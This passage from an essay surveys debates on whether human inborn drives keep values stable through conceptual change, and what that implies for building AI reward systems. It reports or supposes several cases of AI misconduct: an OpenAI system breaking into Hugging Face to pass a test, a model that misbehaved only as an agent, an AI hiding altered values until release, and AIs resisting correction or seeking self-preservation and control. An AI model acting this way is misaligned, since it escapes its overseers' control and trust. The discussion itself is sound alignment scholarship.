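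*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) measured values more directly. The researchers assigned models characters with particular positions on social values and put them through repeated simulated conversations. By the stricter of two measures, only 1.9 percent of GPT-4o's characters had changed position by the end, compared with 6.4 percent for Gemma-4-E4B, a smaller Google model. The bigger problem was that the models struggled to portray people with moderate views in the first place. The low rates of change suggest that a model can keep to an assigned role quite consistently, but they do not show what would happen to values it acquired in training.

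None of these agents comes close to learning over years as a child does. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that current agents cannot reliably improve from experience over long periods. *Always-On Agents* cites a test in which the world changed step by step, and agents kept their memories up to date well under 40 percent of the time. If an agent cannot reliably register that the world has changed, we can infer little from its steady behaviour about how new concepts would affect its values.

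### Changing the concepts instead of the signal

Most of these experiments change what training favours. Betley and colleagues trained their model on insecure code, and Ji and colleagues trained theirs on unsafe answers after safe ones. This is closer to giving a patient a dopamine drug than to teaching a child where milk comes from. A person whose reward signals changed might also come to want different things, so these results do not show that AI values survive conceptual change less well than human values do. The experiments with memory leave the model's basic concepts largely unchanged.

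To test the objection, researchers would have to change a model's concepts while keeping the standard of good and bad fixed. They could do this in a simulated nature reserve, with a model as the warden. At first, the warden has a single concept for all the blue animals. Four in five are living creatures and the rest are robots that look the same. A fixed program reads injuries to living creatures directly from the simulation and deducts a point for each injury the warden leaves untreated, so the score does not depend on how the warden describes the animals.

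Once the warden reliably helps blue animals, the researchers train it to predict the text of field notes that explain how to tell creatures from robots. The notes must not discuss which of them deserve help, since that would teach a value along with the concept. To find out what the fixed evaluator contributes, the researchers would compare four groups:

| Further reading | Injury program keeps training the warden | Injury program stops training the warden |
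|---|---|---|
| Notes that split the concept | A | B |
| The same amount of other text about the reserve | C | D |

All four groups keep making decisions in the reserve, but only A and C receive rewards for them. C and D are necessary because any further training can make a model forget what it has learned. The researchers would also need to check that the concept had split, perhaps by asking which animals will still be moving after a winter without food.

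The main measure could be how often the warden helps an injured creature when this costs it time. The evaluator's protection against conceptual change is then:

protection = (A − C) − (B − D)

Suppose the rates are 88 percent for A, 55 for B, 90 for C and 80 for D. Without the evaluator, splitting the concept lowers the rate by 25 percentage points beyond ordinary forgetting (B compared with D). With the evaluator, it lowers the rate by only 2 points (A compared with C), so the evaluator prevents 23 points of the loss. If B did about as well as D, the learned value would have survived the change without the evaluator, contrary to what the objection predicts. If A did much worse than C, the evaluator would have failed to protect the value.

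The researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as keeping the value, as with the toddler who loved either milk or white drinks. A warden that stops helping robots has kept its concern for creatures that can be hurt but lost its concern for blue animals in general. The researchers could also place some creatures where the injury program cannot detect them. If the warden still helped them, its concern would extend beyond what the evaluator rewards.

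Two more groups could test methods that developers already use. The first would replace the injury program with a reward model that was trained, before the notes arrived, to score the warden. This model might keep rewarding help given to robots, because it too learned a single concept of blue animals. The second group's only constraint would be a penalty for departing from the warden's earlier behaviour, which might preserve the same mistake.

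A single run would not be enough, since Schreiber and Goldstein got different results from the same model with different starting points. The researchers should also vary the wording of the notes, because superficial features of the data strongly affected the results in *An Emergent Mirage*.

A pretrained language model has already read a great deal by people who care about injured animals and not about broken robots, so group B might do well by imitating them. The researchers could therefore repeat the test with a small model that had learned only from the simulation. If the pretrained warden kept its value without the injury program and the small model did not, imitation would explain some of what the objection attributes to innate drives.

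## What the difference does and does not show

People draw different conclusions from the fact that humans keep many of their values while their concepts change:

- Some learning mind can keep its values through such changes.
- AI systems trained by present methods will keep theirs.
- Human development contains a mechanism worth finding and copying.

A person with inborn drives is still a learning mind, so the objection does not refute the claim that a learning mind can have stable values. It does narrow what the human example proves. If hunger, pain and loneliness help keep human values stable, then people are evidence only that a learner with a fixed evaluator can keep its values. We could not infer from them that a learner without one would do the same, or that learning alone is enough.

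The objection most weakens the prediction about present AI systems, because that prediction assumes they resemble people in whatever way matters, and the objection points to a difference that may matter a great deal. If it does, the human case is no longer a reason to expect a trained model to keep its values. The prediction could still be true, since a model might keep its values for some other reason.

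If anything, the objection helps the search for a mechanism. Someone who says that human values are stable because certain circuits keep correcting them has already proposed a place to look.

### Judging a strange future

The strongest case against relying on present methods comes from *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, where Byrnes reconsiders a plan he proposed in 2023. Researchers would find the concept of human flourishing inside an advanced AI, mark it as extremely desirable, and keep any other desire from becoming as strong. The plan is attractive partly because the concept seems so easy to apply to unfamiliar cases. Most people can form an opinion about whether living as a computer program or sharing their neighbours' memories would count as flourishing, although nobody taught them a rule for such cases.

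Byrnes thinks this ease is misleading. Many words mean little more than "good" or "bad" with some description attached. For example, a person who likes salt but dislikes nutmeg might say that salt "seasoned" a dish and nutmeg "contaminated" it. "Flourishing" is largely a word of this kind. To decide whether a strange future counts as flourishing, a person imagines it from several angles and notices how good or bad it seems, relying on inborn reactions each time. The concept extends well to new cases for the trivial reason that people apply it to whatever they end up approving of.

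An AI could learn the word and all its associations without having the reactions. The lack would not show in familiar situations, where the associations agree with one another, but it could show where they conflict. Byrnes gives the example of talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith, which fits some of what people mean by serving a person's wishes and clashes with the rest. Future technology could produce much odder cases, and the AI would have to settle them by a different method than a person would use.

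One objection to Byrnes's argument is that today's language models already answer questions about science-fiction futures sensibly. He responds that these questions are not new to the models, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. A new case would have to be as remote from the training text as the modern world is from an ancient Egyptian's experience. This makes his argument hard to test, because people have reactions to any future that researchers can describe and judge, and a model may have read about those reactions. An artificial world like the simulated nature reserve could only partly solve this problem, since the researchers would still be choosing cases they understood.

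The way developers train models adds to the worry, because normally nothing corrects a model's values once it is in use, and later training on a narrow task can alter its behaviour in unrelated areas. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that less human-like motives make it harder to ensure that an AI acts safely in new situations on the first try that matters.

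One solution would be to give the AI a goal so precise that it would stay unambiguous however the AI's concepts changed. Byrnes does not rule this out, but he knows of no such goal that would be both safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly and useful for protecting society from other, dangerous AIs.

Researchers disagree about how badly things would go if an AI misapplied "flourishing". Some expect it to wipe out humanity, while others expect it to make philosophical mistakes or bring about a future that is good but falls short of what was possible. Byrnes leans towards the grimmer view but admits that this is "a vibe" without much of an argument behind it. He adds that philosophical mistakes can be terrible too, such as the belief that slavery is acceptable.

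### Morality learned from other people

The history of slavery is also a problem for Byrnes's argument. Beren Millidge, a researcher in neuroscience and machine learning, raised it in the comment on the post where he credits culture and reasoning with the rise of utilitarian feelings. For most of history, Millidge says, people lived alongside slaves, saw their suffering every day and had no objection. Most people now eat meat despite the harm to animals. People presumably had much the same inborn capacity for compassion in 1700 as in 1900, so that capacity can't by itself explain why opinion on slavery changed, and it evidently didn't prevent slavery before the change.

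Millidge exaggerates how complete the indifference to slavery was. Enslaved people objected, and in the fourth century the bishop Gregory of Nyssa condemned owning slaves. But slavery lasted for thousands of years among people with ordinary feelings, which is enough to show that consulting one's inborn reactions can give an answer that later generations find monstrous.

Millidge also thinks AI systems probably have something comparable to consult. Models such as Claude already use moral intuitions to reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar situations. He suggests that these intuitions come from similar situations in the training text, from people's discussions of morality, and from the later training in which an AI judge applies Anthropic's constitution. He sees no clear reason to assume that they are worse than human intuitions, though they might be. He would rather have the world run by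 a being with the morality of Claude Opus than by a person picked at random.

This argument rests on Millidge's theory that children learn moral concepts mainly through language, much as a language model does. He thinks these concepts motivate people because they are linked to words such as "right" and "good", which already carry approval. On this view, inborn rewards for food and shelter are powerful, but people in rich countries can usually get both without much effort, so they turn to what they have learned from their culture that they should do. If he is right, an AI that learns from the same texts should form similar moral concepts, and its developers can leave out the selfish drives that compete with those concepts in people.

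Millidge points out that when people hear two ideas together often enough, their approval of one spreads to the other, and he thinks most propaganda works this way. On the same theory, if an AI's values rested entirely on such associations, what it read next could change them, whereas people at least have drives such as hunger and pain that do not depend on what they read.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) reaches a similar position by studying living systems. An organism has to keep itself alive, so evolution gave it internal substitutes for natural selection. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry because of the taste, before any poison can kill it. Language models do not maintain themselves this way, and they take their goals from their users. Heylighen concludes that they have no urge to survive, compete or dominate, but that they still absorb human values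 from human writing, so the remaining task is to make sure they apply those values intelligently.

AI's lack of innate drives reassures Heylighen but alarms Byrnes. Both could be partly right, because an AI without a fear of death may also have no pity. But Heylighen's reassurance holds only if harm comes from an urge to survive or dominate, and the OpenAI system that broke into Hugging Face did so just to pass a test.

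In his reply to Millidge, Byrnes accepts that current language models, as they are used now, are mostly fine because they imitate people. He worries about their successors, which he expects to be a different kind of AI that does not learn by imitation at all. He also expects competition to favour AIs that are forceful and willing to bend rules, because AIs will have to get things done while adversaries try to manipulate them.

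Byrnes maintains that people absorb culture because their innate drives make them want to, and that these drives also limit what a culture can get people to care about. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, draws on compassion, while xenophobia draws on another inborn drive. The limit would explain why no movement campaigns about whether trees have an odd or even number of leaves.

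The leaves illustrate how drives restrict the range of possible moralities. That range is still wide enough to include both abolitionists and slave traders, and Byrnes says that the drives may not determine where people end up within it. A fixed evaluator that allows this much variation would keep human values recognizably human, but it would not ensure that they are good, or even that they stay the same from one century to the next.

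Millidge illustrated this point with the ancient Egyptians, who would probably think badly of modern morality, partly because it neglects the worship of Ra. With enough reflection they might come to agree with us, but we would say that whether or not it were true. Byrnes replied that he might have been thinking about the flourishing argument in the wrong way. His doubt is justified, because the argument treats human reactions as a reliable guide that AI systems lack. If those reactions are unreliable in new situations, an AI without them would differ from people but would not necessarily judge worse. The difference would still be a problem for anyone who wants the AI to share human judgments.

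Millidge's case is therefore stronger for models whose behavior comes mostly from human writing, while Byrnes's is stronger for systems that learn mainly from rewards. Neither author has evidence from a model whose concepts changed while its standard of good and bad stayed the same.

### Simple signals

Turner and Pope accept that inborn signals matter but doubt that they have to be elaborate. Turner reasons in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* that if genes cannot locate learned concepts, they must shape values through fairly simple means, such as the brain's layout, its general learning systems and the settings of each region. Evolution would then have produced human values without a detailed list of them, despite much the same obstacle an engineer faces in trying to make an AI care about something it has not yet learned about.

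*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives an example. Someone tells a joke and a friend smiles. The smile triggers reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to see the friend. These thoughts become more likely in similar situations, and the person gradually acquires a lasting inclination towards friendship without any gene having to contain a description of a friend. Pope expects that engineers will be able to guide an AI's values by similarly indirect methods.

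This reply lowers the standard for an AI counterpart. Developers would only need to build in signals that do for an AI what a smile does for a child, rather than an understanding of friendship. But the reply does not identify those signals, and AI developers today mostly reward models for accurate predictions, answers that people or other models rate highly, and passing tests.

A smile may also work well as a signal partly because a child is weak, and the easiest way for a child to get smiles is to be pleasant to people. Heylighen retells a fable by Yudkowsky about an AI that measures human happiness by counting smiling faces and fills the universe with tiny artificial ones. A signal that is good enough for raising a toddler could fail badly in a learner with that much power, even if the signal stayed the same.

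### Birds and aeroplanes

Pope uses a comparison with birds to answer the common objection that people's ways of caring about one another would not carry over to a much more capable mind. No living bird can lift a tonne, yet the aerodynamic principles that keep a bird in the air also work for aircraft that carry far more. Someone who had watched birds without knowing why they fly would have had no basis for setting a limit on how much a flying object could carry. Pope argues that, in the same way, nobody can say what the mechanism behind human caring cannot do until somebody has worked out what it is.

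This is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses the human case outright, but the same birdwatcher would have had no basis for confidence either. Only some features of bird flight turned out to suit large machines. An airliner's wings generate lift as a bird's do, but they don't flap.

People disagree about how much the Wright brothers learned from birds. Wilbur noticed that birds roll to one side by changing the angle of their wing tips, and the brothers later steered their aircraft by twisting its wings. But Orville compared learning about flight from birds to learning a magic trick from a magician, because people see how the trick works only once they know what to look for. Researchers studying human values may not yet know what to look for. One critic of Turner and Pope likened their advice to announcing that atomic nuclei contain a great deal of energy, which was true long before anyone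 could build a power station. Another reader replied that people had at least been trying hard to harness nuclear energy, whereas hardly anyone in AI alignment had studied how people's values form.

Aeroplanes are also easier to check than an AI's values, because a faulty wing fails in a test flight, while an AI with badly formed values might behave well in every test. The model trained at Anthropic, for example, behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved as an agent.

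Another limit is that people may treat each other decently partly because they are about equally strong. A commenter on Turner and Pope's argument raised this point, adding that people treat animals much worse and that someone all-powerful since birth might never learn to care about anyone. Pope replied that people differ enormously in how much they care about weaker beings, and that these differences are worth studying. A vegan reader added that engineers only need to find out how some people came to care about animals, not reproduce the average human attitude.

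Byrnes made a similar point in reply to a reader. The reader guessed that at least one to five percent of people would keep pressing Omega's button as the offers got worse, and that dependence on others and fear of being caught explain much of people's good behaviour. Byrnes agreed, and said that he cites human kindness only to show that it is possible and makes no claim about how common it is.

Humans also find it hard to tamper with their own drives, since, as Byrnes points out, brain surgery is much harder than editing an AI's code. Another commenter suspected that human values appear stable mainly because people are so limited, and that different parts of those values would be stable if people could rebuild their own minds. If that is right, designers who copied the human evaluator into an AI would also have to keep the AI from changing it.

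However, a capable AI might use the same freedom to protect its values, so one with good values could avoid whatever would corrupt them. People do this in a small way. Byrnes has never smoked because he does not want to acquire a desire for cigarettes. He also imagines a man working on a disarmament project who turns down a drug that would make him content with the world as it is, because he wants the project to succeed.

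This is an alternative to a fixed evaluator, and it could make the prediction about AI come true without any inborn drives. But an AI with bad values would have the same reason to protect them from correction. Which values it protected could depend on accidents of training, including the order in which it acquired them. Foresight also does not solve de Blanc's problem, because an AI can refuse every new desire and still not know what its old ones mean in a new ontology.

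### Changes of worldview that are too mild

Apart from the question of drives, the human evidence may not show whether values survive a complete change of world model. In *Ontological crisis in humans*, Wei Dai (2012) imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house and whose goals refer to everyday objects such as coins. When a prankster replaces its world model with one based on particle physics, the robot crashes. Dai doubts that people have ever been through anything like this.

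The LessWrong wiki's entry *Ontological crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith as a clear human example, since goals that came from religion may suddenly make no sense. Dai finds it a mild case at most, because a world of gods, oneself, other people and inanimate matter is not very different from the same world without the gods. A commenter objected that a person whose only moral rule was to do what God wants would be left with no rules. Dai replied that probably nobody lives by that rule alone, since religious people often disobey what they take to be God's commands, and that those who lose their faith can fall back on the motives they were already acting on.

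Learning physics usually leaves everyday concepts in place too, so, as Dai observes, people never have to decide which movements of particles make up a pain. Human values may therefore last because the concepts they refer to last. If so, the fixed evaluator would have contributed little to their stability, and that stability would not show that human values could survive the loss of a concept as basic as "other people".

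This weakens the claim that some learning mind can survive a deep conceptual change, but it is mildly encouraging about AI. A model that learned new physics could keep its everyday concepts alongside the new ones, as people do. It might not need an anchor for changes of this size.

A few comments on Dai's post describe bigger upheavals. One commenter was depressed for about two weeks after giving up the belief that the universe has a meaning. The depression lifted when they concluded that they cared about things simply because their genes and brain were set up that way. This is close to what the objection would predict, but the commenter's friends and habits presumably stayed the same too, and a single recollection cannot separate the effects of friends and habits from those of inborn drives.

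Childhood is a better case to examine. Another commenter gives the example of a baby learning that a hidden spoon still exists. The baby's picture of the world changes profoundly, but the circuits that supply reward have to work both before and after. A third suggests that values and concepts develop together during childhood and early adulthood and then become harder to change, so older people adjust their views instead of rebuilding them. This would help explain why generations quarrel. It would also mean that adults' values are stable largely because their concepts have stopped changing much, and that the fixed evaluator matters most in the early years.

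In the future, patching may no longer be enough. Dai mentions worlds in which people have countless copies of themselves or merge into group minds. One commenter asks how a democracy should count the votes of someone who can make a huge number of copies. Inborn reactions do not settle this, because a sense of fairness might favour one vote per original person, while sympathy for each copy might favour one vote per copy. Dai takes seriously the possibility that there is no principled way to translate human values into such a world. People, like AIs, may have nothing reliable to guide them through the ontological crises that most concern AI designers.

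### The drive or the learned value

Turner's example of people who care about diamonds raises a different doubt. One commenter knows of nobody who values diamonds for their chemistry, and thinks that marketing turned them into symbols of wealth. Laboratory-grown diamonds offer an informal test because they are the same material as mined ones. Suppose a collector learns that a favourite stone came from a laboratory and no longer wants it. The collector never valued the arrangement of carbon atoms for its own sake, and may have wanted rarity or other people's admiration. Any wish for admiration remains after the collector loses interest in the stone.

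If most cases are like this, people are clearer evidence that drives can survive a change of concepts than that goals about the outside world can. Sotala's account of core values raised the same difficulty for AI designers.

In *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), the philosopher Patrick Butlin considers what an AI should learn if its task is to promote what people value. One candidate is the drives themselves, in the form of the human reward function, which he defines as a person's inborn disposition to treat certain events as good or bad when learning what to value. Food, sex and some social contact count as good, and injury and illness as bad. People have to learn to value ice cream, books and particular friendships, so these are not part of the reward function. Butlin calls the reward function a person's most fundamental values, in the sense that the person learns all the others from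 it and could have learned different ones in other circumstances.

His test is whether a life that scored highly by this standard would be good for the person living it. Such a life would include plenty of food and little physical suffering. If only real relationships bring high social reward, it would also include friends and family. If progress in learning is itself rewarding, as some researchers think, it would include knowledge and achievement too.

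Butlin then gives reasons for pessimism. The brain generates reward signals internally from sensory input, so stimulating it directly might produce a perfect score. Similarly, if pleasure is reward, a highly pleasant life inside a simulation would score as well as a real one, but many philosophers deny that such a life would be good. People may also learn values through several systems that use different reward functions, or may have nothing that fits the theory's definition of a reward function.

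The last possibility affects the objection as well as Butlin's proposal, because several evaluators might change a value in conflicting ways when concepts change. The other difficulties show that a fixed evaluator can help correct values without being a good statement of them. What comes first in learning need not matter most to a person later. For example, parents go hungry to feed their children, although they liked food long before they had children.

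### Whether evolved drives deserve trust

A more basic doubt is whether anyone should trust values that evolution produced. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain this doubt with a thought experiment. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunking arguments apply the same reasoning to values, because natural selection favoured whatever values helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they were correct.

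Some of these arguments target particular values, such as the desire for retribution or the preference for one's own species, while others target morality as a whole. Dale and Saad consider the broader arguments arguably the least plausible, and say that the whole family of arguments is extremely controversial. One reply is that moral facts depend on human attitudes, as facts about etiquette do, so there is no independent truth that evolution could have led us away from. Dale and Saad argue that this reply helps less than it seems to, partly because such theories must still allow that people can be morally mistaken.

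Even the modest versions count against copying a drive just because humans have it. The social circuit Byrnes proposes can produce spite as well as compassion, and both presumably served our ancestors. Engineers would have to use their own values to choose between them.

Debunking arguments could also change an AI's values directly. An AI that first encountered them after training might abandon values that had seemed secure. But an AI trained to accept the good ones might learn to discount favouritism towards one's own species, then also discount attachment to friends and family because that too has tribal origins. An AI whose values had changed might also hide this until its developers released it. Dale and Saad compare this to a child in a strict religious home who sets doubts aside until it is safe to explore them. Keeping the arguments from a capable AI would probably fail, since it could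 find them online, work them out for itself or notice that someone had removed them.

Human drives help protect people from being argued out of their values. A mother who comes to believe that evolution explains her love for her children does not stop loving them, because their smiles and crying still affect her as before. An AI that learned about family affection only from books would have no such reactions, so an argument might change its values more. But drives also make people resist good arguments as much as bad ones. Many people who accept the case against factory farming still eat meat because they like the taste.

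## Proposals for giving AI a steering system

Some researchers want to build something like inborn drives into AI. The evidence from people and animals suggests what a counterpart to the steering system would need:

- Its evaluator has to keep responding to the same events when the AI's ontology changes, as taste does when a child learns what milk is made of.
- Concepts that the AI learns later need a route to the evaluator. A friend's name can set off feelings in a child, although no gene contains the name.
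- The evaluator has to keep acting after a company releases the AI, or nothing will correct the values of concepts that the AI forms in use.
- It has to resist specification gaming by a learner that may become far more capable than its designers.
- It has to make the AI care about the right range of beings, including those it never meets.

These requirements conflict. Taste doesn't depend on concepts, so it meets the first requirement but cannot respond to friendship. The longer an evaluator stays active, the more time the learner has to find its flaws. People don't meet all the requirements either, since they enjoy calorie-free sweeteners and often ignore distant suffering. An exact copy of the human steering system would have the same weaknesses, and an AI could do more damage with them.

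### Two social rewards

Byrnes has made the most detailed proposal. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he notes that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically has a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be, although that function determines what the learner becomes good at.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines that someone has built an AI that learns the way the human cortex does, and that the programmers ask him what reward function to give it. He starts with two drives that he thinks arise from the same circuit in people. *Sympathy Reward* makes a friend's happiness pleasant and a friend's suffering unpleasant. *Approval Reward* occurs when the friend's feelings are about oneself, so being thanked feels good and being blamed feels bad.

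People can also get a weaker Approval Reward from imagining what someone would think of them. For example, a teenager whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little pride when wearing them alone at home. Byrnes suspects that people imagine how others see them thousands of times a day without noticing, and that this is how they come to take pride in qualities such as honesty.

In an AI, Sympathy Reward is meant to produce concern for how people's lives go, and Approval Reward to produce honesty, helpfulness and respect for what other people want. In humans, the same circuit can also produce spite towards enemies. Byrnes would prevent this in an AI by having it treat everyone as a friend. He thinks an AI could stand up to bullies without spite, because sympathy for the victims and some planning would be enough. But in his model, the brain reads other people's emotions with circuits trained on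 its own emotions, so an AI that could not feel spite might fail to recognize it. He allows that an AI might need a small amount of spite, perhaps only during training.

To build Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward into an AI, programmers would first need to locate its concepts of human emotions. They could give the AI emotions of its own, or let it watch videos of people until it forms the concepts and then look for them inside its network. Byrnes leans towards the second method. Ordinary face and speech recognition software could tell the AI when a person is present, which Byrnes hypothesizes inborn circuits do in the brain. The AI would then get Sympathy Reward from watching people and Approval Reward from talking to them, for instance when someone says "great!" after it solves a problem. Programmers could also choose whose approval counts, a choice parents cannot make for their teenagers.

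Looking inside the network would let the reward depend on what the AI believes, just as Byrnes's reluctance to press Omega's button depends on what he believes. A reward based only on outward behaviour cannot depend on the AI's beliefs, so it can penalise only the lies that are detected.

### Bliss, teddy bears and unequal power

Byrnes expects Sympathy Reward to go wrong if it is the AI's only social drive. A powerful AI whose goal was to maximize people's pleasure might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin, or replace humanity with matter arranged to produce nothing but pleasure. Byrnes grants that there are worse futures, but he wants people to be able to go on with ordinary lives or choose very unusual ones. Approval Reward is supposed to restrain the AI, because most people would be horrified if it drugged them.

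Byrnes sees arguments both for and against this restraint lasting. An AI might respect society's norms at every step and still gradually change them until constant bliss seemed acceptable. But he says an AI proud of its integrity could notice the pattern and object to it. He also reasons that a very strong Sympathy Reward would override every other motive and a very weak one would do nothing, so some strength in between should work. This does not follow, because a reward strong enough to affect the AI's choices might already be strong enough to overpower its restraint. Byrnes accepts that the argument is not conclusive and that nobody knows the right strength.

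One reader suggested finding good reward functions by testing many on groups of simulated agents. Byrnes agrees that trial and error may be the only way to set the drives' strengths, but he points out that a search cannot succeed if every candidate is dangerous. The simulation could also mislead the programmers, because an AI raised among other AIs might learn to feel compassion for AIs but not for people.

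This is part of a wider problem of whom the AI would care about. It might be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria. It might also care so much about the "welfare" of teddy bears that it gave them resources people needed. Human instincts can also misfire on lifeless objects. Byrnes speculates that until some time between about 1300 and 800 BC, realistic images in the Near East seemed alive to adults, which would explain why Mesopotamians fed and dressed the statues of their gods and took them to visit other statues.

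Byrnes is inclined to tune the AI to people alone and to let it treat animals well to the extent that people want it to. He notes that people mostly do want this when it requires no sacrifice. Factory farming shows that they often don't when it does, so his choice would pass this human failing on to the AI. It might also leave out digital minds or other new beings, if they turned out to have feelings.

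Byrnes's third worry is that good conduct may depend on people having roughly equal power. He is unusually careful to be honest, and when he is tempted to say something false, he pictures being caught and feeling ashamed. An AI far smarter than everyone around it could make plans in which getting caught was practically inconceivable. An AI that wanted admiration could even alter people's brains so that they adored it.

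Byrnes answers that pride does not always depend on the chance of discovery. Some people care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and they have no plan to manipulate a character who does not exist. Byrnes himself hates to be caught in a lie even when the other person would not mind, but he is happy to annoy people by disagreeing in public if he is sure he is right. He takes this as a sign that he is protecting an image of himself as honest and correct. He also cites Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks stayed fairly sane and humble while governing Singapore for decades. But he notes that people often go badly wrong when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. He concludes that such motives can survive extreme inequality, but only with the right setup.

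The evidence for this is thin. Lee faced courts, voters and foreign governments, so his case provides little evidence about a ruler whom nobody could resist. Byrnes relies on observations about himself, and he has lived his whole life among equals.

A commenter on the same post suggested avoiding the problem by building in a different motive, the aversion to risk that William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley have proposed. Whatever else it wanted, an AI with this motive would prefer a small certain payment to a gamble on taking over the world. Byrnes tested the idea on a case where a company asks such an AI how to stop a rival's dangerous AI. Suppose rebelling would succeed half the time and failure would be a catastrophe. Giving honest advice would be worse for the AI than rebelling unless the advice also had at least an even chance of working, and Byrnes doubts that it would. The AI might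 also take its payment for a plan that sounded good but would fail. The proposal would give the AI a reason to keep its bargains but would not make it care about anyone.

### Pride in telling the truth

Byrnes's favourite version of his plan tries to produce honesty indirectly. He compares two ways a man called Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur. Bob might take up wine to impress friends who admire connoisseurs. Or he might love wine, come to admire other people who know about it, and then take pride in being someone they would respect.

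If programmers rewarded an AI with human approval, as Bob's friends reward him in the first story, Byrnes thinks it would learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because people always react to how the AI comes across, which only sometimes reflects what it did. He would rather give the AI an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding. An AI with these drives might come to admire people who explain things clearly and take pride in telling the truth, even when listeners would rather hear something else. He calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" and would have it advise people on protecting the world from other, dangerous AIs.

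Byrnes admits that this resembles his own temperament and that he is unclear about some of the mechanism. He expects the plan to fail, but he likes the alternatives even less. A love of understanding also gives an AI no reason to care about anyone's welfare, so the plan still needs the two social rewards, and nobody has built any of it.

The proposal provides two things that current language models lack: a route from learned concepts to reward, and an evaluator that would keep acting while the AI is in use. Whether it meets the first requirement depends on the labels that the programmers attach to the AI's concepts. Learning can change the concepts these labels are attached to, unlike a child's taste buds, which are not part of the child's concepts of the world.

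### The updating dilemma

Byrnes's plan would face the updating dilemma described earlier. Suppose the programmers find the pattern of activity the AI uses to represent a person's suffering, label it as bad, and train the AI to react to it with something like displeasure.

If the programmers keep correcting that reaction with new examples, a new technology may cause the labels to differ from what they meant, and the AI will learn to exploit the difference. For example, a labelling program that relies on faces and voices might label everyone on a new sedative as contented, and the AI would then learn that sedating people is good.

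If the AI stops getting new examples, it may later split its concept of suffering, as the toddler split the concept of white drinks. It might learn to tell an injured runner from an exhausted one who is glad to be in the race. Without an example to show which runner the old reaction fits, it could end up stopping marathons because the runners are exhausted, or ignoring a runner with a broken leg.

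In July 2026 Byrnes paired this with what he calls the value drift dilemma. If designers do not lock in values such as the belief that torture is bad, they cannot predict what the AI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. If they do lock them in, they rule out moral progress and make the AI brittle when its concepts change. He describes how he kept rejecting plans because of one side of a dilemma, then rejecting the alternatives because of the other, until he decided that any plan would have to accept one of the two.

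In both dilemmas, Byrnes leans towards continuing to update and leaving values open, as people do. He gives two further reasons to think the risk is bearable. An AI with foresight could act to preserve the values that matter to it, although this would protect bad values as well as good ones. And if its main job was to think and advise people, many of the new technologies that might mislead it would not exist until after it had started work on the problem. He concedes that this would only delay the risk, since hard thinking about philosophy could change the AI's ontology without any new technology.

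As people keep learning, they find ways to exploit their own reward functions, such as drugs, sugar and gambling. Their limited abilities and other people's objections contain the damage. A much more capable AI would have fewer such constraints, so the human example is weaker support than it seems for letting an AI keep learning.

### LeCun's unchangeable cost module

The computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed a fixed evaluator for machines in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. His design has a world model that predicts the results of possible actions, and a cost module that scores them. The cost of a state s has two parts:

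C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

The intrinsic cost (IC) measures the machine's immediate discomfort. Designers write it by hand, and learning never alters it. The trainable critic (TC) learns to predict future intrinsic cost. The machine simulates several courses of action and picks the one with the lowest total cost. When a robot's battery is low, IC is high, and the critic assigns a lower cost to standing near the charger because charging has followed before. IC therefore corresponds to the steering system and TC to a value function.

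LeCun made the intrinsic cost fixed so that the machine would not drift towards bad behaviour. He suggested it might include pain, hunger for energy, curiosity, and satisfaction at interacting with people or seeing joy in people nearby. Another module, the configurator, can change the weight of each drive from moment to moment, much as hunger changes the value of milk.

In 2023 Byrnes argued that the design leaves the technical alignment problem unsolved, and in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* he calls LeCun's analysis of these drives "cursory and flawed". He does credit LeCun with having a proposal, since most researchers in the field have none. Byrnes thinks such proposals skip the hardest step, finding a reward function that would make a machine care about people for their own sake. Somebody would have to turn an English description such as "joy in people nearby" into a program.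 A program that looked for smiles would reward forced ones, and one that responded only to people nearby would give the machine no reason to care about anyone else.

The design also fails to guarantee the first requirement, even though its evaluator never changes. The intrinsic cost module does not observe the world directly. It receives a description from a perception module, which does learn:

cost of a scene x = IC(e(x))

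Here, e is the learned perception module. Suppose it describes each scene with two numbers, the first for heat and the second for brightness, and IC penalizes the robot for the first. If further training leads the perception module to use the first number for brightness, the robot will start avoiding light and stop avoiding fire, even though IC has not changed. Designers could prevent this by giving IC its own thermometer and battery gauge, as the brainstem has its own input from the tongue, but no comparable sensor exists for joy.

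Later work has developed the world model more than the drives. In 2025 LeCun and his colleagues at Meta released V-JEPA 2, which learned from video and could plan the movements of a robot arm. The planner looks for actions whose predicted result is close to a picture of the goal. People supply the picture each time, so the robot has no inborn drive to satisfy. In his talks LeCun has described a broader approach, objective-driven AI, in which people set a machine's tasks while permanent "guardrails" limit how it may carry them out. He has since left Meta and founded a company that builds world models.

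### Hinton's maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, brought the idea of built-in drives to a much wider public. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*, reports a talk that Hinton gave in Las Vegas in August 2025. Hinton expects any capable AI agent to try to stay alive and gain more control, because both help with almost any goal. He doubts that people can dominate something smarter than they are. A baby controlling its mother is the only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, so he wants developers to give AI a mother's concern for her child. He added that most such AIs would not want to remove the instinct, "because they don't want us to die".

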